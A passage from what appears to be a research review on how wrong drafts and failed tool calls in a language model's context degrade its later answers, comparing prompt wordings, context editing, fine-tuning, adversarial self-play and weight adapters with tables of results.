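If copying causes most of the harm, the wording of the error message should matter little. Gumaan tested this on the same failed calls. Cutting the message down to the name of the error lowered the log-probability of a repeat by 0.28 nats, and adding a hint about the right argument lowered it by 0.20. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python often does, raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.71 nats. When the same call had already failed twice, it rose by another 3.33 nats.

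The instruction "Do not repeat a call that has already failed" changed the log-probability by +0.07 nats, which is also indistinguishable from zero. Gumaan tested it on only two models, and attributes its failure to a general weakness of instructions that name what they forbid. But this instruction doesn't name the specific call that failed. A simpler explanation is that models this small can't connect a general rule to a particular string earlier in the context.

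Changing the call itself had much larger effects. When a short description of the failure replaced the call, the log-probability of a repeat fell by 13.22 nats, and greedy decoding reproduced the call in at most 2% of cases. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the call. Gumaan also tried having the software that picks tokens block the last token of a failed call whenever the model had written all the tokens before it.

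Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 office tasks on its own, with up to six steps for each (all figures in %):

| Treatment of the failed call | Tasks completed | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, with its error message | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Kept, plus "do not repeat" | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Replaced by a description | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Kept, with the exact string banned | 42 | 8 | 12 |
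| Replaced and banned | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Deleted | 33 | 80 | 67 |

Deleting the call did worst, as expected with greedy decoding. Of the single changes, the ban reduced repeats the most, but it didn't help the agent complete more tasks. In one run, the agent got around the ban by adding pieces of the error message to its wrong call as an extra argument, which didn't fix the call.

The instruction had the opposite result, with no clear effect on repeats but 14 completed tasks instead of 10. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. Four extra tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that an instruction can be useful without having its intended effect.

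### Why these results may not carry over to large models

The models in these tests had at most 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM2 was the only family tested at several sizes. In the office test, its copying term fell from 21.7 nats at 135 million parameters to 16.1 at 360 million and 11.7 at 1.7 billion, while its meaning term stayed between 2.2 and 2.5. Larger models in this family therefore copied less but used the error message no better.

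A straight line fitted to all six models, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero corrective gain at 37.6 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan reports the estimate mainly to warn against using it, and the warning is right. The trend might continue, level off or reverse, and these tests did not let the models reason at length before acting.

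Corrective gain also measures only the exact string, so a model that made the same mistake in a differently worded call would appear to have learned from the failure. The measure is useful for tool calls, where exact repeats are a real problem, but it would miss most reuse of a method in mathematics.

### Telling a model not to use a word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested prohibitions that do name what they forbid. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 prompts with a single word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. It did so once normally and once with an instruction not to use that word. Rana called the word's probability without the instruction the semantic pressure, *P*<sub>0</sub>, and fitted this curve to 40,000 answers:

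$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76\,P_0}}$$

A word with an initial probability of 0.5 would appear in about 17% of answers despite the instruction. In the data, the violation rate rose from 5% for words with an initial probability below 0.2 to 44% for words at 0.8 or above.

Rana found that in most of these failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not by enough to keep the model from using it. Sometimes the instruction raised the probability instead, much as telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of one. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model went on to use the word, and in 13% of those where it didn't.

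The prohibition clearly helped with the most likely words. Combining Rana's figures for successes and failures gives an average drop of about 0.56 in their probability. For the least likely words, the prohibition made almost no difference on average, because small reductions in most prompts offset large increases in a few.

Attention simply copying the forbidden word doesn't seem to explain the failures either. The model attended more to the word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. In the last layers, attention made the word less likely while the feed-forward networks made it more likely, so attention can carry an instruction as well as a mistake. In failures, attention's effect was weaker and the feed-forward networks' effect was stronger.

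In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues studied nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 20 billion parameters. Each prompt named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word became more likely soon after the instruction, especially when the text that followed was about the same topic. The researchers traced most of this increase to 15–20 attention heads, mainly in the middle layers.

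The experiment doesn't show that the prohibition caused the rebound. Its main measure compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest stretches of other text, so it would also rise if any recent mention made a word more likely. The comparison without the prohibition can't rule this out, because it also removed the mention of the word. Niu and colleagues had already found that words become more likely after appearing in a context for any reason. A fairer comparison would mention the word in both prompts and forbid it in only one.

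GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or no rebound. But it was among the models that lost the most accuracy when Cheng and colleagues planted wrong drafts, so being able to avoid a word evidently doesn't protect a model from a wrong solution.

Avoiding a method also differs from avoiding a word. A user can forbid "95.04" in the coat problem, but a model told not to add percentages back to the sale price has to recognise that step in any wording. If Rana's curve has a counterpart for methods, a prohibition would fail most often when the method is the model's own first choice, as it is when a model retries after its own mistake.

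### Moving the draft and dropping the check

Cheng and colleagues varied the prompt around their wrong drafts. The standard prompt gave instructions, then the problem, the draft and a short reminder. Models tend to use the beginning and end of a long context more than the middle, so the researchers moved the problem to the start and the draft to the middle.

Cheng and colleagues tried the new order with three models on three tests. Accuracy rose in five of the nine combinations, and the largest gain was 8.3 points, for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025. Accuracy fell in the other four, and GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 81.0% to 55.5% on CRUXEval-I. The researchers say the change partly helps but don't discuss this drop. A loss that large makes the new order hard to recommend in general.

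The other change was to stop asking the model to check the draft step by step and give a verdict. The prompt still said that the draft might be wrong and that the model could reuse sound ideas from it. This changed accuracy as follows (in percentage points):

| Model | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | CRUXEval-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +4.5 | +2.5 | +6.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +21.7 | +9.8 | +2.7 |
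| Nemotron-32B | +2.1 | −10.0 | −1.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | −3.0 | −7.8 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.9 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.4 | −8.4 | −1.8 |

Both GPT-OSS models did better on every test when they weren't asked to check. Without that instruction, the other four models did clearly worse on the science questions, and their other results changed little. Accuracy remained below the clean-slate level in all 18 combinations.

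The split on GPQA Diamond may arise because its questions are multiple-choice. A model that doesn't examine the draft can accept the draft's answer letter without doing any work that would expose the error. In a mathematics problem, the model probably has to do some of the calculation anyway, and a compulsory check may keep it working on the draft's argument instead of looking for another. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-OSS's different behavior, which presumably results from its training.

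### Asking a model to check itself

Self-checking also had mixed results in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues told models to begin each turn by checking the total they had last reported and, if it was wrong, to add up the whole history again before processing the new word. The instruction seems sensible, since the context still contained everything needed to compute the correct total.

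The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning for this test, became more accurate in the early turns. But checking used many more tokens per turn, so the models filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, although their earlier errors hadn't been affecting them much. The researchers read these models' reasoning and found that the check itself often failed, sometimes because of a new arithmetic mistake.

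A check is therefore another task the model can get wrong, and it adds text to the context. Similarly, in the code-repair experiment, asking small models to explain a failure before rewriting the program never clearly beat blind resampling.

### Presenting the draft neutrally

The usual advice against anchoring is to ask for fresh thought. Cheng and colleagues cite Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) as a sign that step-by-step reasoning can help a model reconsider a misleading hint. But a hint provides much less than a full solution, because it contains an answer without an argument to follow.

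The best evidence that wording can help with full solutions comes from *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its prompt gives the problem, introduces the draft as "a previous attempt", and then asks the model to "solve the problem independently". It doesn't indicate whether the attempt was right, and it doesn't ask the model to check or correct it.

They used this prompt in a loop. The model solved a problem from scratch and then solved it ten more times, each time with only its latest solution in the context. The draft contained the written solution without the long chain of thought behind it. The models were three sizes of Qwen3, all with thinking on, and the tests were five recent mathematics competitions (average accuracy in %):

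| Model | First attempt | After ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 66.3 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test, and fell only for the smallest model on AIME 2025, by about one point. In a similar loop, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined instead.

The comparison with a majority vote also came out differently. By its fifth attempt on two of the competitions, Qwen3-4B was more accurate than a vote among ten independent solutions and had generated 68.6% fewer tokens. When both methods used about the same number of tokens, the loop was still ahead by 2.1 points.

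### Fixing and breaking answers

Wu and colleagues explain the improvement with two rates. The fix rate *f* is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right in the next attempt, and the break rate *b* is the probability that a right answer becomes wrong. If accuracy is now *A*, it will next be

$$A' = (1-A)\,f + A\,(1-b)$$

The loop helps as long as it fixes more answers than it breaks, which means that (1 − *A*)*f* has to be greater than *Ab*. If the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches the point where the two are equal:

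$$A_\infty = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, the fix rate was 3.84% and the break rate 1.96%. The model's first attempts were right 53.8% of the time, so out of 1,000 answers, 538 would be right and 462 wrong. The next attempt would fix about 18 of the wrong answers and break about 11 of the right ones, a net gain of 7. If both rates stayed the same over repeated attempts, accuracy would approach 3.84/(3.84 + 1.96), or about 66%.

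These rates are averages over the whole loop and can't have been constant. Constant rates would have given an accuracy of about 59% after ten more attempts, but the model reached 63.6%. The fix rate was probably higher in the first few rounds, when the wrong answers still included some that were easy to correct.

The 39% limit for GPT-OSS-20B's loop comes from the same formula. The model fixed 17.5% of wrong answers and broke about 27% of right ones. Both rates are far higher than Qwen3-4B's, but the two sets of problems differ, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of the models.

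### How much the neutral wording contributed

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Wu and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, using Qwen3-4B on the same two competitions (all figures in %):

| Draft and instruction | Accuracy after ten more attempts | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution, presented neutrally | 63.6 | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| Full solution, "check and correct" | 60.4 | 2.12 | 1.24 |
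| Final answer only | 59.3 | 7.01 | 3.95 |
| Solution to a different problem | 50.6 | 14.43 | 13.80 |

The first attempts scored 53.8%, and the neutral prompt raised this by about 9.8 points. An instruction to check and correct the draft raised it by 6.6 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement didn't depend on the neutral wording. The remaining 3.2 points came from letting the model decide how to use the draft. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the neutral introduction from that of the request to solve the problem independently.

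Models made fewer corrections when the prompt asked for them. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found in mathematics, where the larger Qwen3 models scored 2 to 4 points higher on HMMT 2025 when the prompt did not ask for a check. The two groups used different prompts but found about the same small advantage from leaving the request out. On science questions, though, the same family of models scored 8 to 12 points lower without the request, and Wu and colleagues tested only mathematics.

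The model also changed its answer less often when it saw a full solution than when it saw only the final answer. Including the derivation roughly halved both rates. This helped overall because the model kept more of its correct answers, but it also made the model less likely to change a wrong answer.

### Why this doesn't contradict the losses from wrong drafts

Cheng and colleagues measured what happens when every draft is wrong. In Wu and colleagues' loop, more than half the initial drafts were correct, and a draft that helps the model keep a correct answer can offset one that keeps it following flawed reasoning.

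A made-up example shows that both results can hold for the same model. Suppose a model solves half of a set of equally hard problems when it starts from scratch, 10% after a wrong draft, and 95% after a correct one. Wrong drafts lower its success rate by 40 percentage points, which is severe contextual drag. But its fix rate is 10% and its break rate is only 5%, so its accuracy in a loop would climb from 50% towards 67%.

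Qwen3-4B may have had the same problem. It fixed 14.43% of its wrong answers after seeing a solution to a different problem, but only 3.84% after seeing its own solution. Part of this difference comes from which answers were left to fix. In a loop that keeps correct answers, the wrong ones soon come mostly from the hardest problems, while a loop with unrelated solutions keeps breaking answers that are easy to get right again. Even so, the model nearly always stayed wrong after seeing its own wrong solution.

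One of the printed examples shows how slowly the model can abandon a wrong answer. A stick has one red end. Someone repeatedly picks a piece at random and breaks it in half, and the task is to find the expected length of the piece with the red end after five breaks. The answer is 63/256. Among 11 independent attempts, two were right and three gave 1/10, so a majority vote would have chosen 1/10. In the loop, the model still answered 1/10 on the tenth attempt and switched to a correct argument only on the eleventh.

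In another example, a geometry problem, the model corrected its coordinates on the tenth attempt but still reported its old answer. It changed the answer on the next attempt.

A cleaner test would give Qwen3-4B only wrong drafts, present them neutrally, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy on the same problems without a draft. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results show that neutral wording can make a refinement loop work, but not whether it reduces the harm from a wrong draft.

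This matters for coding agents, which can often detect a failed attempt by running tests. If a program fails its tests, there is no correct answer to preserve, so the break rate is irrelevant. It matters only whether the model is more likely to succeed with the failed program in its context than without it. A prompt that works mainly by protecting correct answers is of little use in this case.

### Which wording helped which model

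The best and worst results for each change show how much depends on the model and the task (accuracy in %, except for the last row, which gives tasks completed):

| Change to the prompt | Model and test | Before | After | Clean slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request to check the draft | GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 20.5 | 42.3 | 58.6 |
| No request to check the draft | Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 34.2 | 22.7 | 57.6 |
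| Problem first, draft in the middle | Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 80.4 |
| Problem first, draft in the middle | GPT-OSS-120B, CRUXEval-I | 81.0 | 55.5 | 89.2 |
| Neutral wording instead of "check and correct" | Qwen3-4B, AIME and HMMT 2026 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| "Do not repeat a failed call" | Qwen2.5-0.5B, office tasks | 42 | 58 | – |

For GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, dropping the check recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the wrong draft. Moving the problem to the start recovered 56% of Nemotron-32B's loss on the same test. Both gains are substantial, but each change also did serious harm elsewhere. Labelling the draft as wrong was more dependable, though it too made GPT-OSS-120B worse at mathematics.

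The neutral prompt and the request to check and correct both raised Qwen3-4B above its clean-slate accuracy, but many of the drafts in those loops were correct. When every draft was wrong, neither moving the draft nor dropping the check brought any model back to its clean-slate level. Such a prompt is worth testing on one's own model and comparing with blind resampling, because a wording that helps one model can hurt another.

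## Editing the context and retraining the model

Rewording the prompt leaves the wrong draft in the context. The software that runs the model controls what each new call contains, so it can delete the draft, cut parts of it, or have the model rewrite it before using it. Developers can also retrain the model so that a wrong draft harms its answers less.

### Revising and filtering a draft

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning up a draft before the model solves the problem. Both call the model several times. Later calls receive only the answer text from earlier ones, not the chain of thought.

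Revising takes two calls:

1. The model receives the problem and the draft, and writes an improved solution that corrects any mistakes.
2. In a new context, the model receives the problem and the revised solution, and solves the problem.

Filtering takes three:

1. The model receives only the problem. It writes a high-level plan, including a checklist for testing an answer, but no calculations and no final answer.
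2. The model receives the problem, the plan and the draft, and lists the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the plan.
3. In a new context, the model receives the problem and this list, and solves the problem.

When a model revises a draft, a wrong solution in that draft can influence the revision. Filtering uses a plan from a call that never received the draft. Cheng and colleagues think this difference is why filtering restored accuracy more consistently.

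The last call in both methods doesn't ask the model to check what it has been given. The fair comparison is therefore with an unedited wrong draft and the same instructions (accuracy in %):

| Model | Test | Clean slate | Unedited draft | Revised | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
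| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2024 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | CRUXEval-I | 67.5 | 38.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |

The measured benefit of filtering for GPT-OSS-20B depends heavily on the baseline. The model scored 17.5% on AIME 2024 with the standard prompt, which asks for a check, and nearly 36 points higher with filtering, but two-thirds of that gain comes from dropping the request to check.

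Across six models and eight tests, filtering beat the unedited draft in all 48 combinations, and revising did so in 47. Filtering matched the clean-slate score in only 19 combinations and revising in 13, of which 12 were in competition mathematics. Revising never matched it on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Redux or the Game of 24. A revised draft is a complete solution with a final answer that the model can adopt, whereas a filtered list of steps may not contain a final answer.

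The extra calls seem to help by themselves, since some scores, such as Nemotron-32B's 92.0%, are well above the clean-slate score. Revising gives a model two attempts at the problem, and filtering makes it think about the problem three times. A fair control would use the same number of calls but no draft, for instance by having the model write a plan and then follow it.

The results were also less stable than they appear from the first row of the table. With two wrong drafts instead of one, Qwen3-32B's filtered score fell from 58.4% to 31.7% on GPQA Diamond but rose from 39.1% to 66.9% on MMLU-Redux. Cheng and colleagues don't explain either change, and it is hard to see how contextual drag could produce both.

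Editing at least doubles the number of model calls per answer. With *k* drafts, revising takes *k* + 1 calls and filtering takes *k* + 2, unless the model handles several drafts in one call, which often makes the cleaning worse. If a draft program has failed its tests, it is known to be wrong, so the software can delete it and get the clean-slate score from a single call. Editing is worth the extra calls only when the draft may be right, or contains partial results that would take a lot of computation to find again. Cheng and colleagues tested both methods only on wrong drafts, so it's unclear how much of a correct draft would be left after filtering.

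### Keeping only the latest turns

Using a sliding window takes much less computation. The software keeps the last few turns and drops everything older, without judging what was right or wrong. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues is nearly ideal for this method because the model needs only the last total and the new word, as long as the dictionary stays in the prompt. A short window would address both causes of declining accuracy in that experiment by limiting the length of the context and removing most old errors.

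The window wouldn't repair a wrong total, though. If the last total is off by 10, every later one will be too, and the model can no longer add up all the words from the beginning.

A window works badly when a task depends on information from before the window begins. In Serval's experiment, the model had to flag any code it had seen before, and a code could return after 300 records. With a window of 50 records, the model would be unable to recognise those repeats. The coding system AIDE in effect had a window of one attempt, because its debugging prompt covered only the latest faulty program, and it reintroduced a bug it had already fixed.

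### When deleting a failure causes repetition

Two experiments described earlier seem to conflict on whether deleting a failed attempt helps. In code repair, small models solved more tasks with blind resampling than with their failed program in the context. In Gumaan's office tasks, deleting the failed call did worse than any other treatment, with 80% of failed calls repeating an earlier one.

The difference comes from how the software picked tokens. Gumaan's agents used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Deleting a failed call restored the context that had produced it, so the agent made the same call again. Each task allowed six steps. If an agent failed at the first step and repeated the call in the other five, five of its six failures would be repeats, or 83%, which is close to what Gumaan measured.

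The code-repair models sampled at random, so each retry from the original prompt was an independent attempt. If a model solves a task in 30% of fresh attempts, its chance of at least one success in eight retries is 1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or 94%. With greedy decoding, all eight retries would repeat the first failure.

Deletion therefore works only if something else changes between attempts, such as the random choice of tokens.

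### Training a model to start afresh

Deletion requires software that can identify which attempt to delete. Cheng and colleagues tried to train the model to do something similar itself. In what they call fallback behaviour, the model checks a draft and, if it finds an error, starts again as though the draft weren't there.

They chose GPT-OSS-20B, the model that had suffered most from wrong drafts, and built the training examples as follows:

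1. They selected 40,000 mathematics problems that a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved less than half the time, and collected drafts from five open-weight models.
2. GPT-OSS-20B checked the drafts. The researchers kept a check only if its verdict agreed with the known answer to the problem.
3. After each check that rejected a wrong draft, they added a sentence saying that the model needed to think about the problem again. They then pasted in a correct solution, with its chain of thought, that GPT-OSS-20B had written without seeing any draft.
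4. After each check that accepted a correct draft, they added a short text that reused the draft's answer.

This gave 40,000 examples with wrong drafts and 40,000 with correct ones. Training then raised the probability of each text given everything before it. For wrong drafts, this pushes the distribution of solutions after a draft and a verdict, π(· | *x*, *c*), towards the clean-slate distribution π(· | *x*), so the model learns to write what it would have written without the draft, even though the draft remains in the context.

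The table compares the fine-tuned model with the original one, including the original without the request to check (accuracy in %):

| Test | Clean slate | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, fine-tuned | Wrong draft, no check | Correct draft | Correct draft, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 46.6 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
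| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 30.1 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 42.3 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on every test with wrong drafts, but the gains were small except on AIME 2024, and accuracy never reached the clean-slate level. Leaving out the request to check requires no training and gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on all four tests.

When the drafts were correct, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points. Overcautious rejection of good drafts can explain at most part of this drop. If the model had rejected every correct draft on HMMT 2025 and then solved the problems as well as it did before fine-tuning, it would have scored 58.6%, and every draft it accepted would have raised that score. It scored 49.1%, so it must also have become worse at solving problems, at least after a check. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long checks may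 leave less room for the solution. They don't report the fine-tuned model's clean-slate score, which would show whether it had become weaker in general.

Whether the fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how many drafts are correct. On AIME 2024, the fine-tuned model does better than the original when fewer than about half of the drafts are correct. The limit is roughly a fifth on the two HMMT tests and 7% on AIME 2025. If drafts are that unreliable, it's simpler not to show them to the model.

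The researchers also tried GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with wrong drafts in its context by 1.9 to 5.0 points. They attribute the smaller gains to the reward, which doesn't specifically teach a model to start again. But they don't say whether the training prompts contained wrong drafts. If few did, the model would have had little chance to learn to resist them.

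### Reinforcement learning with planted errors

Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the training prompts, either as a user's suggestion or as earlier assistant turns. They trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions, rewarding each correct answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions without planted errors.

They report that accuracy with wrong assistant answers in the context was on average 43% higher than after ordinary training, and 60% higher with a wrong suggestion from the user. A second training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gained 34% and 35%. The averages hide large differences (accuracy in %):

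| Model and test | Planted error | None planted, untrained | Planted, untrained | Planted, ordinary training | Planted, trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC | Three assistant turns | 85.7 | 55.4 | 70.9 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | User suggestion | 91.4 | 71.6 | 14.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU-Pro | User suggestion | 45.1 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GPQA Diamond | Three assistant turns | 13.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 33.8 |
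| Qwen3-4B, GPQA Diamond | Three assistant turns | 40.9 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 17.7 |

On ARC, a set of school science questions that the models also trained on, training with errors eliminated the harm in the two cases shown, but not for Qwen3-4B. Part of the 60% comes from a poor comparison, since ordinary training had made Qwen2.5-3B collapse to 14.4% there. On tests they hadn't trained on, the models recovered only some of the time. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, gained almost nothing on GPQA Diamond.

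Gemma's score of 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is suspiciously high. A model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three options would score 33.3%. Without any planted answer, the trained Gemma scored 14.1%, so it seems to have done better with wrong answers in its context than without them. If it were ignoring them, the two scores should be similar. The 14.1% score is also below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were invalid, so the planted turns may also have shown Gemma how to format an answer.

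If a model learns to avoid whatever answer it is shown, it will do badly when that answer is right. Nam and colleagues don't report how the trained models respond to correct answers in the context.

In a test of whether the training helps models correct themselves, each model made three attempts in a row, with its earlier answers in the context and no feedback. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% after three attempts, both before training and after training with planted errors. Gemma was an exception, scoring 34.8% after training with planted errors, compared with 26.8% after ordinary training. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, the differences were at most about two points.

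Nam and colleagues explain that resisting a bad context restores a model to how well it could do without that context. This may not be enough when a model has just failed on its own, because the problem may be too hard for it. The planted errors in multiple-choice questions were also random options, while a model's own mistake is usually the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

### Training against an adversary

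Random wrong options are fairly easy to resist, and a model could learn more from errors designed to fool it. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, had a single model play two roles, a "polluter" that corrupts a piece of reasoning and an "agent" that has to recover from it. They call the method GASP. It works as follows:

1. The researchers keep only mathematics problems that the model solves four times out of four, so that a later failure is likely to come from the corruption.
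2. The model writes a correct solution. The software cuts it off at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and sets aside roughly the next 10% of the solution as the clean passage.
3. The polluter rewrites this passage so that it reads naturally but contains a misleading step.
4. The agent continues from the corrupted passage. It gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right, and the polluter gets a reward of 1 if the answer is wrong.

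As the agent gets harder to fool, the polluter has to find better corruptions, so the difficulty rises automatically.

At first the agent rarely recovers, and this is a problem for GRPO, which Li and colleagues used for both roles. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of answer *i*, *R̄* and σ<sub>*R*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every answer fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. With a 2% chance of recovery per answer and eight answers per group, all eight would fail in 85% of groups.

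Li and colleagues therefore added what they call repair guidance. The model sees the clean and the corrupted passage side by side and writes a short correction. Training then makes this correction more likely when the model sees only the corrupted passage. A stronger model could also write the corrections, but a model has difficulty learning from text it would almost never write itself. In their derivation, the improvement from one training step is roughly proportional to the probability the model being trained already gives the correction.

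They tested recovery on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using only problems the model had solved in all four of its attempts. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions, so the agent couldn't have learned the habits of this particular polluter. For Qwen3-8B, the results were (in %):

| Training | Accuracy without corruption | Recovery from corrupted reasoning | Correction of its own failed solutions |
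|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 14.7 | 4.2 |
| Self-play only | 87.3 | 44.4 | 6.4 |
| Self-play with GPT-5's corrections | 89.9 | 66.9 | 8.8 |
| Self-play with its own corrections | 93.7 | 98.7 | 10.7 |

Three smaller models improved in the same way, with recovery rising from 12–14% to 96–99%. The starting figures are surprisingly low, because von Recum and colleagues found that models nearly always recovered from a single inserted step. The corruptions here were designed to mislead and could be longer than one step, which may explain some of the gap.

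The last column is closer to contextual drag, because the model saw a complete wrong solution of its own and had to revise it. Even after training that made recovery from planted errors almost perfect, the model corrected only about one in ten of these solutions, which agrees with what Nam and colleagues found. Some of the corrections may be luck on a second try, so it would help to know how many of these problems the model would have solved in a fresh attempt. The trained model also failed on fewer problems to begin with, so those left were presumably harder.

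Li and colleagues used a small maze to study why guidance helps. They trained a program to reach a goal from one starting point and then moved it to a misleading corridor. With only a reward for reaching the goal, it wandered for a long time and partly forgot the route it already knew. With guidance based on its own successful returns to that route, it learned to get back quickly and kept its old skill. Similarly, corrections from GPT-5 changed the language models' internal representations more than the models' own corrections did, and accuracy on unrelated questions also fell more.

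### Storing the lesson outside the context

Another option is to learn from a failed attempt and then remove it from the context. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such method. When an agent fails a task, it reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The software uses these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights about 0.02% of the model's size, while the original weights stay fixed. The agent then retries the task with the adapter loaded. If it fails again, it makes a final attempt without the adapter.

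On the 165 assistant tasks in GAIA, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B solved 38.8% on its first run and 55.8% with this method. Storing the lessons in weights scored 10.3 points higher than putting reflections on the failure into the context. Retrying without any lesson, with three runs in all, gained 10.9 points over the first run, which is more than half of the method's 17-point gain. The method's last attempt, made without the adapter, is also a plain retry.

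A better test is whether agents keep succeeding on tasks they previously failed. Kansal and colleagues took 185 such tasks from three benchmarks and gave agents three more encounters with each task, with up to two attempts per encounter. Agents with adapters succeeded in all three encounters on 18.9% of the tasks, nearly double the 9.7% for ordinary retries. But even with adapters, agents failed at least one encounter on more than 80% of the tasks.

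A model can still apply a lesson where it doesn't fit after the lesson has been moved out of the context. Loading an adapter meant for a different task made the model perform worse than the original, so the software compares descriptions of the old and new tasks before it loads an adapter.

Intervening on attention heads would avoid both deletion and retraining. Cheng and colleagues cite two such methods, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) and by Li, Chen and Tong (2025), for cases where the context conflicts with facts the model has learned. The model already has a competing answer in those cases, but on a hard problem it has to find a better method first, so weakening the draft's influence may not be enough.

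### Resisting wrong drafts and using correct ones

A developer who shows drafts to a model wants it to keep good ones and recover from bad ones. Let *A<sub>0</sub>* be the model's clean-slate accuracy, and *A<sub>c</sub>* and *A<sub>w</sub>* its accuracy with a correct and a wrong draft. Showing the draft is better than deleting it if the share of correct drafts is greater than

$$\frac{A_0 - A_w}{A_c - A_w}$$

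On AIME 2024 with the standard prompt, the original GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with wrong drafts, 73.1% with correct ones and 51.9% with no draft. Drafts therefore raise its average score only if more than (51.9 − 17.5)/(73.1 − 17.5), or 62%, of them are correct. Fine-tuning made the model much less sensitive to whether the draft was right, but didn't make drafts useful. The fine-tuned model scored 40.6% with wrong drafts and 50.6% with correct ones, so even if every draft were correct, it would do slightly worse than the original model with no draft. The same is true on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

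Cheng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and utilization, meaning the use of helpful context. A simple model with invented numbers shows where such a trade-off could come from. Suppose a model either adopts a draft's answer or ignores the draft completely, and is right half the time when it works alone:

| Judge | Correct drafts adopted | Wrong drafts adopted | Accuracy, correct draft | Accuracy, wrong draft |
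|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Strict | 60% | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Accurate | 90% | 10% | 95% | 45% |

Making the lenient judge stricter gains 15 points with wrong drafts and loses 15 with correct ones. Making it more accurate gains the same 15 points without losing any with correct drafts. The trade-off therefore comes from poor judgement, and a model that could reliably tell right drafts from wrong ones would largely avoid it. Real models also have to ignore a draft completely once they have rejected it, which this example assumes.

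Other methods may have a milder trade-off. Switching off five attention heads in GPT-J reduced the harm from wrong examples and did little damage when the examples were correct. GASP raised accuracy on ordinary problems, but its main tests didn't include complete correct drafts, so it isn't yet clear whether the trained models would use such drafts well.

### The limits of one instruction

Filtering is distinctive because it generates the plan in a call that doesn't contain the draft. A single prompt can't reproduce this step, because even if a user asks for a plan before the solution, a draft already in the context can influence the plan too.

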